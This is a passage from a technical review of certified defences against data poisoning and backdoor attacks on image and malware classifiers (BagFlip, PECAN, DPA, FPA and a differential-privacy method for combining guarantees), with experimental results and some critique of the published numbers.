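The KL formula fails as the noise disappears. When ρ approaches 1, ln(ρ/γ) grows without limit and the formula's radius shrinks to zero, even though BagFlip then becomes bagging and still has a radius of 391. The formula is most useful for a rough estimate when the attacker changes very few features and the noise is fairly strong.

### One alphabet for features and labels

To certify against FLₛ, BagFlip treats each training example's label as one more feature. The recurrence is then almost the same as before, with d + 1 features for each training example and d for the test input, which has no label for the attacker to change.

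This shortcut requires labels and features to have the same number of possible values and the same keep and flip probabilities. Black-and-white images of the digits 1 and 7 meet this condition because pixels and labels both have two values. Black-and-white images of all ten digits fail it because there are ten labels but only two pixel values. As Rose and Oprea point out, BagFlip cannot certify dirty-label attacks on data with binary features and more than two classes. It can still certify label-only attacks on all ten digits, because it then adds noise only to the labels.

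The shared noise level is a drawback even with two classes. At ρ = 0.8, an average of 20 of the 100 labels in a bag are wrong. An image with a fifth of its pixels flipped may still be recognizable from the rest, but each training example has only one label, so if that label is flipped, the model trains on the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues list this uniform noise as a limitation of BagFlip and suggest setting separate noise levels for labels and for the most important features. The condition on the number of values comes from counting the label as a feature, and Rose and Oprea remove it by giving labels their own noise.

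## What BagFlip certifies in experiments, and at what cost

Zhang and colleagues tested BagFlip in 2022 on two image datasets and two malware datasets. For each setting, they trained 1,000 models and used a confidence level of 99.9%. They reduced every feature to two values, or four for CIFAR-10's colour photographs.

| Dataset | Training examples | Test inputs | Features | Bag size, trigger-less tests | Bag size, backdoor tests |
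|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 60,000 | 10,000 | 784 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50,000 | 10,000 | 3,072 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| EMBER (malware) | 600,000 | 200,000 | 2,351 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Contagio (malware) | 6,000 | 4,000 | 135 | 30 | 30 |

The base learner was a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) for Contagio and a neural network for the other three datasets. Some tests used only two classes: the digits 1 and 7, the digits 0 and 1, or the aeroplanes and birds from CIFAR-10. BagFlip-0.8 means BagFlip with keep probability ρ = 0.8, so the noise flips a fifth of the features.

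### Attacks on the training set alone

The table gives certified accuracy on MNIST when the attacker changes one pixel in each poisoned training image and leaves the test image alone.

| Poisoning fraction R | Bagging, k = 100 | Bagging, k = 80 | BagFlip-0.9 | BagFlip-0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.5% | 93.6% | 93.6% | 90.7% |
| 0.5% | 66.8% | 71.1% | 76.0% | 73.9% |
| 1.0% | 0 | 0 | 27.7% | 46.2% |
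| 1.5% | 0 | 0 | 4.0% | 33.4% |
| 2.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24.2% |
| 2.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.1% |

Bagging does best when there is little poisoning, and BagFlip-0.9 overtakes it at R = 0.19%. At 1%, or 600 poisoned images, bagging certifies nothing, while BagFlip-0.8 certifies almost half of the test images. BagFlip-0.8 still certifies a few at 2.5%, or 1,500 poisoned images.

The noise also reduces agreement among the models. To certify an image at R = 0.5%, bagging with k = 100 needs a lower bound of 89.4% on the winner's vote share. BagFlip-0.8 needs almost the same bound, 89.6%, at R = 1%. Two-thirds of the test images met bagging's requirement, but fewer than half met BagFlip's. BagFlip still does better at high R because bagging would need an impossible vote share there.

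The size of the lead depends on the bag size, k. Zhang and colleagues chose k = 80 so that bagging would match the accuracy of BagFlip-0.9 without poisoning, but they report no such match for BagFlip-0.8, which is less accurate. With k = 50, bagging could certify up to about R = 1.3%, and at R = 1% it would need a vote share of 89.5%, almost the same as BagFlip-0.8 needs with k = 100. Which defence then certifies more images depends on whether models agree more often after training on 50 unaltered images or on 100 images with a fifth of their pixels flipped, and the published scores do not show this. BagFlip might also do better with other settings, but Zhang and colleagues did not search for the best ones because each trial takes so much computation.

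On EMBER, with one altered feature per program, bagging and BagFlip-0.95 give similar results up to R = 0.13%. At 0.20%, or 1,200 poisoned programs, BagFlip-0.95 certifies 57.4% of the test programs. Bagging certifies none with k = 300 and 14.7% with k = 280. On CIFAR-10, all certified radii are small because each model needs a bag of 1,000 photographs. At that bag size, bagging can certify against at most about 32 poisoned photographs out of 50,000, and BagFlip against fewer than 40.

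If the attacker can change only labels, bagging does better than BagFlip on MNIST. Each example has just one label, so a budget of one change per example doesn't restrict the attacker, and BagFlip's noise lowers accuracy without any gain. BagFlip still beats LabelFlip, an earlier defence that adds noise to the labels of the whole training set. On MNIST, LabelFlip's normal accuracy was below 60%, compared with 89.2% for BagFlip-0.95. At R = 0.83%, LabelFlip's certified accuracy was below 20%, compared with 38.9% for BagFlip-0.95.

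### Larger changes to each example

BagFlip's advantage over Bagging shrinks as s, the number of features the attacker can change per example, increases. On MNIST, BagFlip-0.8's certified accuracy falls as s rises from 1 to 2 to 4, and at s = 8 it is almost as low as for an attacker who can rewrite whole images. Bagging's certified accuracy is the same for every s, and from s = 8 onwards it is higher than BagFlip-0.8's.

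Eight pixels are only 1% of an MNIST image, but changes to them are easy to detect through the noise. If an attacker changes eight pixels, at least five of them show the attacker's value in 94% of noisy copies of the poisoned image, compared with 1% of noisy copies of the original. The worst-case base learner can therefore recognize a poisoned image almost as reliably as it could without noise. If the attacker changes only one pixel, it shows the attacker's value in 80% of noisy copies of the poisoned image and 20% of noisy copies of the original.

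When the attacker can make unlimited changes to each poisoned MNIST image, bagging is better than BagFlip at every R. At R = 0.53%, bagging with k = 100 certifies 61.5% of the test images, compared with 56.7% for BagFlip-0.9 and 39.2% for BagFlip-0.8. Bagging with k = 80 certifies 68.1% at the same R.

EMBER is an exception. At R = 0.20%, BagFlip-0.95 certifies 30.4% of the programs even against unlimited changes, while bagging again certifies none with k = 300 and 14.7% with k = 280. Noise cannot hide unlimited changes, so the gain must come from the models' votes. The noise lowered normal accuracy from 82.7% to 79.2%, but it apparently led more of the models to agree on the programs they classified correctly.

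### Backdoor attacks

For backdoor attacks, Zhang and colleagues compared BagFlip with FeatFlip and RAB on two-class problems. In the comparison with FeatFlip, the attacker may change one feature or the label of each poisoned training example. In the comparison with RAB, the attacker may change only one feature of each. In both comparisons, the attacker may also change one feature of the test input.

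| Dataset and measure | Earlier defence | BagFlip, weaker noise | BagFlip, stronger noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 and 7 | FeatFlip | ρ = 0.95 | ρ = 0.9 |
| Normal accuracy | 98% | 97% | 97% |
| Certified at R = 0 | 36% | 81% | 72% |
| Certified at R = 0.5% | 0 | 60% | 46% |
| Certified at R = 1% | 0 | 0 | 4% |
| MNIST 0 and 1 | RAB | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.7 |
| Normal accuracy | 100% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
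| Certified at R = 0 | 74.4% | 98.4% | 98.0% |
| Certified at R = 1.5% | 0 | 96.5% | 95.8% |
| Certified at R = 3% | 0 | 84.6% | 91.9% |
| CIFAR-10 aeroplanes and birds | RAB | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.7 |
| Normal accuracy | 73.3% | 73.1% | 71.7% |
| Certified at R = 0 | 0 | 16.8% | 41.0% |
| Certified at R = 0.1% | 0 | 11.0% | 34.6% |
| Certified at R = 0.2% | 0 | 6.8% | 29.2% |

Certified accuracy is below normal accuracy even at R = 0, because the attacker can still change the test input. On the digits 1 and 7, BagFlip-0.95 can rule out a successful one-pixel change only if about 996 of the 1,000 models agree, and 81% of the test images reached that level.

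More noise can raise or lower the certified share. On the digits 1 and 7, where the noise also flips labels, the less noisy BagFlip-0.95 certifies more images than BagFlip-0.9 at R = 0 and R = 0.5%. On the aeroplanes and birds, where the noise flips only features, lowering ρ from 0.8 to 0.7 reduced normal accuracy by 1.4 points but raised certified accuracy at R = 0.1% (10 of the 10,000 training photographs) from 11.0% to 34.6%.

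Zhang and colleagues plot BagFlip's backdoor results for the full MNIST dataset and Contagio without listing the numbers. For MNIST, the required vote shares allow a rough estimate. To certify an image against a backdoor attack at R = 1%, BagFlip-0.8 needs a lower bound of 95.6% on the vote share. It needs nearly the same bound for a trigger-less attack at R = 2%, where 24.2% of the images qualified. Probably fewer images qualify for the backdoor attack, because the models also have to classify a noisy test image.

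### Which comparisons are like for like

Zhang and colleagues took FeatFlip's scores from its original experiment, which used 100 training images, rather than rerunning it. BagFlip could draw its bags from all 13,007 training images of a 1 or a 7. A fairer test would still put BagFlip ahead at 65 poisoned images (R = 0.5%), because FeatFlip could not certify that many with any realistic number of models.

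BagFlip's own scores on these digits do not fit the bag size of 100 the paper gives for this test. With ρ = 0.95, k = 100 and R = 0.5%, a certificate would require a vote share of about 99.15%. After the correction for 2,163 test images, even 1,000 unanimous votes support a share of only 98.5%, so the 60% in the table should be impossible. A bag size of 50, which Zhang and colleagues used for the digits 0 and 1, would allow all the reported scores.

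RAB's scores also come from its original paper. Zhang and colleagues left out the Bonferroni correction for BagFlip in this comparison because RAB certifies one test input at a time. Without it, BagFlip-0.8 needs about 994 of 1,000 votes, rather than 999, to certify an image of a 0 or a 1 at R = 3%. The 99.9% confidence then applies to each certificate separately, not to the whole set.

For the same comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained BagFlip on data in which a BadNets attack had already poisoned 10% of the examples. The certificates do not cover that attack because they assume no labels are changed, and BadNets relabels the images it marks. The scores therefore measure how much poisoning beyond the BadNets attack the predictions could withstand.

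### CIFAR-10 and EMBER

BagFlip produced no useful backdoor certificates on the full CIFAR-10 dataset or on EMBER. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was zero even at R = 0, meaning that with clean training data, BagFlip could not guarantee any correct prediction against a change to one colour value of the test image.

The four colour levels are part of the reason. The noise must have a reasonable chance of changing a feature of the clean photograph to the attacker's value, but with four levels a flipped feature can take any of three other values. At ρ = 0.9, a feature takes the attacker's value with probability 3.3%, compared with 10% for a binary feature. This raises the required vote share at R = 0 from 94.4% to 98.1%. With 10,000 test photographs, 1,000 unanimous votes support a share of 98.2%, so one dissenting model would lose the certificate. At ρ = 0.95, even a unanimous vote of 1,000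 models would not be enough. Zhang and colleagues used these two noise levels in their trigger-less tests on CIFAR-10. Stronger noise would lower the required share, but the models would learn from more heavily corrupted photographs.

On EMBER, the certified radius was almost zero. The published curves end at a poisoning fraction of about 0.004%, or 24 of the 600,000 training programs. Zhang and colleagues used bags of 3,000 programs for this test, ten times as many as in the trigger-less test, so each bag contained ten times as many poisoned programs on average.

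### How large a trigger the certificates cover

All of BagFlip's backdoor scores are for a single altered feature. On MNIST a feature is one pixel, but on CIFAR-10 it is one of a pixel's three colour values, so altering a whole pixel can mean changing three features. To certify a CIFAR-10 image against three changes, even BagFlip-0.7, which uses the strongest noise in these tests, would need a vote share of about 99.6%. A sample of 1,000 votes is too small to establish a share that high, even if the votes are unanimous.

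Backdoor experiments often use a small square patch as the trigger, and a 3×3 patch in a black-and-white image changes nine pixels. With BagFlip-0.8 and a clean training set, certifying one image against such a patch would require a vote share of about 99.99% and about 85,000 unanimous models. At the speed of the MNIST experiments, training them would take one GPU about eight weeks.

A trigger can also be faint but spread over the whole image. Rose and Oprea point out that limiting the total size of a change does not usefully limit how many features change. BagFlip can therefore certify no more than bagging against an attacker whose changes are limited only in total size, and bagging does not protect the test input.

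Certificates for small changes also don't help against every kind of backdoor. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) gives semantic and physical backdoors as exceptions. A semantic backdoor's trigger is an ordinary property of the scene, such as a car of a certain colour, while a physical backdoor's trigger can be a real object in front of the camera. Either trigger may involve thousands of pixels. The paper also warns that a certificate can cover too much, because some small changes should alter the prediction. For instance, adding a horizontal line at the top of a handwritten 1 turns it into a 7. One-pixel certificates are far too small to have this problem.

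*Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024) also criticises the small size of certified triggers, citing a smoothing defence that certified only 36% of MNIST against changes to two pixels per image. FeatFlip certified the same percentage on the digits 1 and 7, but for an even smaller budget of two changes in the training set and test image combined. For cybersecurity data, the paper lists only Nested Training, which uses an ensemble to clean the training data, although Zhang and colleagues had tested BagFlip on two malware datasets two years earlier.

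### The cost on MNIST

Training BagFlip's 1,000 models on MNIST took about 16 hours on a single GPU, or just under a minute per model. Bagging takes about as long, because adding noise to a bag requires little extra work. At prediction time, both defences run all 1,000 models on every test input and look up the certified radius in a table.

Zhang and colleagues needed 85 hours on one processor core to compute BagFlip's table exactly, and 2 hours when they ignored bags with many poisoned examples. Bagging's table took 16 seconds, and RAB needs none because it has a formula for the radius. The 2-hour computation takes an eighth as long as training. A defender who wants to try another bag size or noise level has to repeat both the training and the table computation.

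Rose and Oprea later found a way to compute the same certificate in fewer steps. Their number of steps grows with k²·s², whereas that of BagFlip's exact method grows with d³ + k²·d². For MNIST with k = 100 and s = 1, the two expressions come to 10,000 and about 6.6 billion. These figures omit constant factors, so they don't give the ratio of running times, but they suggest that the table need not take long to compute when the attacker changes few features.

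BagFlip's guarantee also covers only a fixed number of predictions, which is set in the Bonferroni correction. Once the defender has made that many, keeping the guarantee requires training a new set of models, which Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation of probabilistic defences. Planning for more predictions weakens the guarantee only slightly. With ten classes, raising the number from 10,000 to a million lowers the bound for a unanimous vote from 98.2% to 97.7%. PECAN, a later defence that uses BagFlip as a baseline, avoids the problem because it is deterministic and can therefore reuse its models indefinitely.

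### A later check of the certificate

Rose and Oprea also derived BagFlip's certificate in a different way, and their result matches the original exactly. This confirms the radius calculation but not the accuracy scores, since they did not retrain BagFlip's models.

The certificate may understate how robust BagFlip is. The proof treats the positions drawn from the training set as part of the outcome, so the worst-case base learner can use the original position of each example in its bag. If the attacker has poisoned the example at position 500, this learner can change its answer whenever the bag contains that example and the noisy pixels suggest poisoning.

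BagFlip's models receive only the noisy examples, without their positions. A poisoned example could be mistaken for a noisy copy of another training example, which makes the attack harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues proved that their bound is tight only for learners that know the positions. A proof restricted to learners that don't know them might certify robustness to more poisoned examples from the same votes, but Rose and Oprea do not calculate how many more.

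## Fixed partitions in place of random noise: PECAN and feature partitions

At the end of their paper on BagFlip, Zhang and colleagues suggested developing a deterministic, model-agnostic defence against both trigger-less and backdoor attacks. Eight months later, the same researchers presented *PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023), which is deterministic and covers both kinds of attack but does not work with every type of model. It replaces the random bags with fixed parts of the training set, and the noise on the test input with a separate proof for each model.

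### One poisoned example, one vote

PECAN builds on Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which Levine and Feizi introduced in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) as a defence against trigger-less attacks. The defender splits the training set into non-overlapping parts, trains one model on each part and combines their predictions by vote.

A hash function assigns each example to a part. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide the sum by the number of parts and use the remainder as the part's number. An example's part depends only on the example, so adding, removing or reordering other examples never moves it to another part. An attacker who inserts or deletes one example therefore changes one part and at most one vote. Altering an example counts as a deletion plus an insertion, because the altered version may be assigned to a different part.

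Each vote that moves from the winner to the runner-up shortens the winner's lead by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the prediction is safe against r insertions and deletions as long as

r ≤ (n₁ − n₂)/2.

Ties go to the label with the smaller number, so the defender subtracts one from the lead if the runner-up would win a tie.

The proof requires training to be exactly repeatable, because otherwise a model trained on an untouched part could change its vote for reasons unrelated to the attack. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each part before training and fix the random seed. They use a different seed for each part, which makes the models' mistakes less alike.

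DPA certified at least half of the MNIST test images against more than 500 inserted or deleted training images. This requires a lead of more than 1,000 votes, so DPA must have split the training set into more than 1,000 parts, with fewer than 60 images each on average. On CIFAR-10, it certified half of the test images against nine insertions or deletions.

Like bagging, DPA does not limit what a trigger in the test input can do. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that these defences still stop a backdoor attack if the trigger would fail without poisoned training data. PECAN does not need this assumption.

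### Counting only certified votes

For each test input, PECAN runs an evasion certifier on every model to try to prove that no allowed trigger would change that model's prediction. If the proof fails, the model "abstains", meaning the defender treats its vote as one the attacker controls.

In most of their tests, Zhang and colleagues use a certifier for neural networks called CROWN-IBP. It calculates upper and lower bounds on the network's score for each label over all allowed versions of the input. If the lower bound for the predicted label is above the upper bound for every other label, no trigger can change the prediction. The bounds are loose, so some models abstain even though no trigger would change their prediction.

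Let N₁ be the number of certified votes for the winning label, N₂ the number for the runner-up and N₃ the number of abstentions. An attacker who inserts or deletes r training examples can change at most r certified votes. In the worst case all r move from the winner to the runner-up, and the trigger also hands the runner-up every abstaining model. The winner then keeps N₁ − r votes and the runner-up has N₂ + r + N₃. The prediction is safe if

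r ≤ (N₁ − N₂ − N₃)/2,

with the same correction for ties.

Suppose 100 models vote on a program, with 80 certified votes for "malicious", 8 for "benign" and 12 abstentions. The certified radius is (80 − 8 − 12)/2 = 30 insertions or deletions, or 15 altered programs. An attack of that size can leave the vote at 50 to 50, in which case "malicious" wins if it has the smaller label number. If all 12 abstaining models predicted "malicious", DPA would count a lead of 84 votes and certify 42 insertions or deletions, so each of these abstentions lowers the radius by one. If more than 50 models abstain, PECAN certifies nothing, even with clean training data.

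With three or more labels, the published rule can give too large a radius. Zhang and colleagues choose the runner-up by its total votes, including those of abstaining models, but N₂ counts only its certified votes. For example, if label A has 60 certified votes, label B has 21 votes, all from abstaining models, and label C has 19 certified votes, then B is the runner-up, N₂ is 0 and the rule gives a radius of 19. But an attacker who moves 11 votes from A to C and uses the trigger to win the 21 abstaining models gives C 51 votes against A's 49. The true radius is 10, which the defender gets by setting N₂ to the certified votes of whichever rival label has the most. The malware results below involve only two labels and are unaffected, but some of the certified radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10 could be too large.

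PECAN covers more kinds of poisoning than BagFlip. The attacker may insert, delete or completely rewrite training examples and change their labels. Only the trigger in the test input has to be small, and the evasion certifier sets that limit. Zhang and colleagues also tested triggers that shift every pixel of the test image by up to 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy was similar with these triggers and with a one-feature trigger. BagFlip has no useful certificate against changes spread over a whole image.

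### PECAN compared with BagFlip

Zhang and colleagues compared the two defences on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and EMBER with a one-feature trigger. They report the poisoning fraction R in terms of altered examples, each of which counts as two units of PECAN's radius. The table shows the results on MNIST. The third column follows from the vote-counting rule and assumes that all the models agree and none abstains.

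| Parts | Images per part | Highest R that PECAN could certify | PECAN ahead of BagFlip, same type of network | PECAN ahead of BagFlip, BagFlip's original network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | 0.25% | up to 0.23% | up to 0.23% |
| 1,200 | 50 | 0.5% | up to 0.42% | up to 0.39% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 1.25% | at every R | up to 0.63% |

For the fourth column, both defences used a simple fully connected network, and BagFlip drew bags of 200 images. For the last column, BagFlip used the convolutional network and bag size of its original tests, 100 images. With these settings, it certified some images at values of R between 0.98% and 1.63%, where PECAN certified none. The last column is probably more useful to a defender, because one of BagFlip's advantages is that it works with any model.

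On CIFAR-10 and EMBER, where BagFlip had almost no backdoor certificates, PECAN had higher certified accuracy at every R. PECAN still covers only small amounts of poisoning. With 100 parts, it can cover at most 25 altered photographs out of 50,000 on CIFAR-10, and with 400 parts, at most 100 altered programs out of 600,000 on EMBER.

Training on one GPU took 5.0 hours for 600 MNIST models, 5.9 hours for 1,200 and 10.5 hours for 3,000. The CIFAR-10 models took 0.6 hours and the EMBER models at most 1.3. PECAN computes the radius by subtraction, so it needs no lookup table. BagFlip's table took 8 hours to compute in this comparison, up from 2 hours in its original tests.

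PECAN must run the evasion certifier on every model for each new input. This takes seconds with CROWN-IBP on small networks, but CROWN-IBP does not yet work on datasets as large as ImageNet. A stronger certifier took 42 minutes to check one photograph from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, on 100 larger networks.

PECAN also works only with types of model for which someone has built a deterministic evasion certifier, so it is not model-agnostic in the way BagFlip is.

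### Tests on real backdoor attacks

Zhang and colleagues also tested PECAN against two published attacks. One was BadNets without label changes, which poisoned 0.2% of the training images and put an 8×8 patch on photographs of birds to make the model classify them as aeroplanes. The other, on MNIST, used nine different 4×4 patches meant to make the model classify other digits as 0. Against both attacks, PECAN used PatchGuard++, an evasion defence designed for patches.

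Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 95.5% of the triggered bird photographs and 84.9% of the triggered digits. PECAN reduced these rates to 0.9% and 0.5%, but it abstained on about three-quarters of the triggered bird photographs and classified only 23% correctly. Friendly Noise, a defence without a proof, let 16.7% of the attacks through but classified the other 83.3% correctly.

The evasion certifier, PatchGuard++, contributed nothing to the MNIST result. It has a setting that trades off abstentions against successful attacks, and the value chosen for MNIST makes PECAN identical to DPA. Splitting the training data was enough on MNIST, presumably because the patches do little harm on their own. Zhang and colleagues chose the setting that gave the largest gap between accuracy and attack success, but a defender who does not know the attack cannot measure that gap.

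The second attack was XBA (explanation-guided backdoor attack), which places its trigger in the features that matter most to a malware detector. It altered three features in 600 of EMBER's training programs (0.1%) and the same features in the malware at test time. PECAN used 3,000 parts.

| Defence | Triggered malware labelled benign | Triggered malware labelled malicious | Abstained | Accuracy on clean test data |
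|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 32.8% | – | 98.4% |
| Isolation Forest (filters the training data) | 28.7% | 71.3% | – | 94.2% |
| DPA alone | 33.9% | 41.9% | 24.2% | 79.1% |
| CROWN-IBP alone | 6.6% | 28.9% | 64.5% | 62.0% |
| PECAN | 2.2% | 29.5% | 68.4% | 42.4% |
| PECAN, always answering | 25.5% | 74.5% | – | 89.2% |

The 2.2% are ordinary mistakes of the detector rather than real successes for the attacker. PECAN gave these programs a certificate that covers the whole attack, so an ensemble trained on clean data would also have labelled them benign without the trigger.

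The drawback is frequent abstention. PECAN abstained on 56% of the clean test data. A certificate against 600 altered programs has to cover 1,200 insertions and deletions, so N₁ must exceed N₂ + N₃ by at least 2,400 out of 3,000 votes, although each model is trained on only about 200 programs.

If PECAN has to answer every time, its advantage over Isolation Forest shrinks to about three points. Isolation Forest's result has a standard error of almost nine points, so the test does not show which is better.

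Zhang and colleagues suggest using PECAN alongside defences without proofs, which have trouble finding a small number of poisoned examples. In the XBA test, the filter that caught the most poisoned programs caught 204 of the 600, but it removed 122,323 training programs in total. Another filter removed 647 programs, none of them poisoned. An attacker who has to exceed PECAN's radius must poison more examples, which may make them easier to detect.

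### Splitting the features

A defender can split the features instead of the examples. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, call this method feature partition aggregation, or FPA. Every model trains on all the examples but uses only its own share of the features. On MNIST, one model might use 13 pixels of every image and another model 13 others.

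If an attacker changes one pixel position, only the model that uses this position is affected. It makes no difference whether the attacker changes the pixel in one training image, in all 60,000 or in the test image as well. The certificate has the same form as DPA's:

r ≤ (n₁ − n₂)/2,

but r now counts feature positions. A position that the attacker changes in both the training data and the test input counts once. Hammoudeh and Lowd give the example of a network of sensors in which each sensor supplies one feature. An attacker who controls a single sensor can corrupt every training example and every test input, and a defence that limits the number of poisoned examples gives no guarantee.

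By contrast, BagFlip limits the number of poisoned training examples and the number of changes to each, but the attacker may choose different features in every example. If a one-pixel trigger sits in the same corner of every training image, it uses only one position of FPA's budget, whereas BagFlip cannot certify anything close to 100% poisoning. If the attacker instead marks 20 images with one pixel each, all in different places, the attack uses 20 positions of FPA's budget but is a poisoning fraction of only 0.03% for BagFlip.

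Hammoudeh and Lowd used FPA to certify 41% of CIFAR-10 test images against changes to 25 pixel positions, and note that this allows 1.25 million altered pixels across the 50,000 training images. These pixels must all be in the same 25 positions, so an attacker who changed 26 pixels, each in a different position, would exceed the limit.

Certified accuracy also depends on how the defender divides the features. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so Hammoudeh and Lowd spread each model's pixels evenly over the image. On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points over a random division.

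They also replaced the simple vote with a run-off between the two leading labels. Each model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher, so models that first voted for a third label still affect the result. With the run-off, at least half of the MNIST test images were correctly classified and certified against changes to 12 pixel positions, compared with 9 under the simple vote. On CIFAR-10 the number rose from 11 to 13. The best earlier defence against evasion attacks reached 10 on both datasets, and its certificates did not cover changes to the training data.

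Certifying an MNIST image took 3 milliseconds. Ordinary accuracy at these settings was 87.2% on MNIST and 62.4% on CIFAR-10. It rose to 96.1% and 75.0% when Hammoudeh and Lowd aimed for 10 positions instead.

FPA's main certificate holds only if the attacker leaves the labels unchanged, because every model trains on all the labels. Zhang and colleagues state that FPA cannot handle changed labels, inserted examples or deleted examples, but Hammoudeh and Lowd provide additional theoretical results for changed labels.

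In the XBA test, which used one fixed three-feature trigger, FPA did better than PECAN. It let only 0.7% of the triggered malware pass as benign, and its accuracy on clean data was 76.4%. When Zhang and colleagues changed the attack to use three different triggers, FPA had to cover nine features, and the share of triggered malware it recognized fell from 34% to 13%. PECAN recognized 37%. Against the BadNets patches, FPA needed so many models that each received only 4 or 14 pixels, and it abstained on every image.

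### Deterministic and probabilistic certificates

DPA, PECAN and FPA count their votes exactly, so their certificates have no sampling error, and the defender can reuse the same models for any number of test inputs without a statistical correction. In BagFlip, by contrast, 1,000 unanimous votes on an MNIST image support a lower bound of only 98.2% on the winning label's share of the vote.

The disadvantage of fixed parts is that an attacker who knows the hash function can put each inserted example into a different part and spoil as many votes as possible. With bagging, the defender draws the bags at random after the attack, so some bags contain several poisoned examples and others none. When each model learns from 100 MNIST images and all the models agree, DPA's guarantee covers 300 inserted images or 150 altered ones. Bagging's guarantee covers 406 and 393, even after allowing for sampling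 error.

Levine and Feizi still report larger median certificates for DPA than for bagging on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and argue that replacing random draws with fixed partitions has little effect on certified accuracy.

Fixed partitions also tie the number of models to the amount of data each one gets. A DPA defender who wants more votes has to split the same data into smaller parts, whereas a bagging defender can train more models without making the bags smaller. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) loosens this link by using each example to train several models in a fixed pattern. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding this method and run-off voting to PECAN.

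A certificate without sampling error can still understate how much poisoning a prediction would survive. DPA's rule is hard to improve if the attacker fully controls every model whose part of the training data contains a poisoned example. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit for all defences against trigger-less attacks. It conjectures that if even the best learner needs m clean examples to classify an input correctly, a training set of n examples can tolerate only about n/m poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, DPA with such a learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

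PECAN's certificate is looser for two reasons. It treats every abstaining model as controlled by the attacker, although some abstain only because CROWN-IBP's bounds are imprecise. Like bagging, it also assumes that altering a single pixel in a training image gives the attacker complete control of the model trained on that image. BagFlip's noise makes its certificate depend on the size of the change, which helps explain why BagFlip could still certify some MNIST images at poisoning fractions where PECAN certified none.

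## Composing training and test guarantees through differential privacy

PECAN works only with models that have an evasion certifier. A defender could instead add Gaussian noise to the test input, which works with any model. The certificate would then have to cover two unrelated sources of randomness, one in training and one at test time. BagFlip's counting argument handles random bags combined with random flips, but any other combination would need a new argument.

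In May 2026, Saxena and colleagues proposed a general method for combining training and test guarantees. They took it from differential privacy, where researchers often have to add up the effects of thousands of small random steps. The method builds on Schuchardt's 2026 dissertation, which relates robustness certificates to privacy certificates.

The simplest way to combine two bounds is to apply one after the other. If a trigger can lower the winning label's vote share from 95% to 74% at worst, and poisoning can change at most 10% of the votes, the winner keeps at least 64%. This bound is valid, but it may be looser than necessary because the two worst cases may not be able to happen together. The looseness is small with two components, but when training consists of thousands of random steps, the separate bounds can add up to more than 100% of the votes, and the combined bound then gives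 no guarantee.

### From a privacy guarantee to a vote share

Under differential privacy, the probability of any set of outcomes on one dataset is at most e^ε times its probability on a neighbouring dataset, plus δ. In privacy research, neighbouring datasets usually differ in one person's record, but for a backdoor certificate they are the clean data and any version the attacker can produce within the budget.

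As in PixelDP, a winning label with vote share p on clean data keeps a share of at least

(p − δ)/e^ε.

PixelDP uses one pair of values for ε and δ. But every procedure satisfies many pairs, because a larger ε allows a smaller δ. The privacy profile δ(ε) gives the smallest possible δ for each ε. Saxena and colleagues use the whole profile and choose the pair that gives the best bound.

For each ε, the privacy profile is the largest hockey-stick divergence that any allowed attack can cause. To calculate this divergence for one attack, one takes each outcome's probability on clean data, subtracts e^ε times its probability on attacked data, and adds up the positive results.

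In the earlier four-outcome example, the clean probabilities are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and the attacked probabilities are 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4. The winning label has a clean vote share of 0.95.

| e^ε | δ(ε) | Lower bound on the attacked vote share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 1/2 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 1/10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The best bound, 0.8, equals the exact Neyman–Pearson bound for these numbers and requires an ε of about −1.39. If ε must be non-negative, the best bound this formula gives is 0.65.

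The two methods agree because they describe the same curve, the function β* from RAB's proof, which gives the lowest chance of missing an attack at each rate of false alarms. Privacy researchers call it the trade-off function, written f here. The Neyman–Pearson lemma finds each point on the curve by sorting the outcomes by likelihood ratio. The privacy profile describes the curve by its tangents: each ε gives a straight line that never rises above the curve, and the highest line at any point touches it. In symbols,

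f(a) = max over ε of e^(−ε) · (1 − δ(ε) − a).

With a = 1 − p, this is the best of the lower bounds on the attacked vote share. Earlier work had proved the equivalence for symmetric relations between datasets, and Saxena and colleagues extended it to asymmetric ones, such as "the attacker has added ten examples".

For several classes, RAB's condition β*(1 − p_A) + β*(p_B) > 1 becomes

max over ε of e^(−ε) · (p_A − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε) · (1 − p_B − δ(ε)) > 1.

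Again, p_A and p_B are the bounds on the winner's and runner-up's vote shares. With two classes, the terms are equal, so the winner has to keep more than half of the votes.

### Adding up the losses

Privacy profiles are useful because a computer can combine many of them. The calculation uses the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for an outcome drawn from clean data. When two random components are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so their privacy losses add.

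BagFlip's recurrence already adds up privacy losses like this, one poisoned example at a time. Combining two distributions in this way is called convolution. In the earlier example with binary features and ρ = 0.8, each outcome's privacy loss is −t·ln 4, where t is the number that the recurrence adds up.

Saxena and colleagues turn this into a general procedure:

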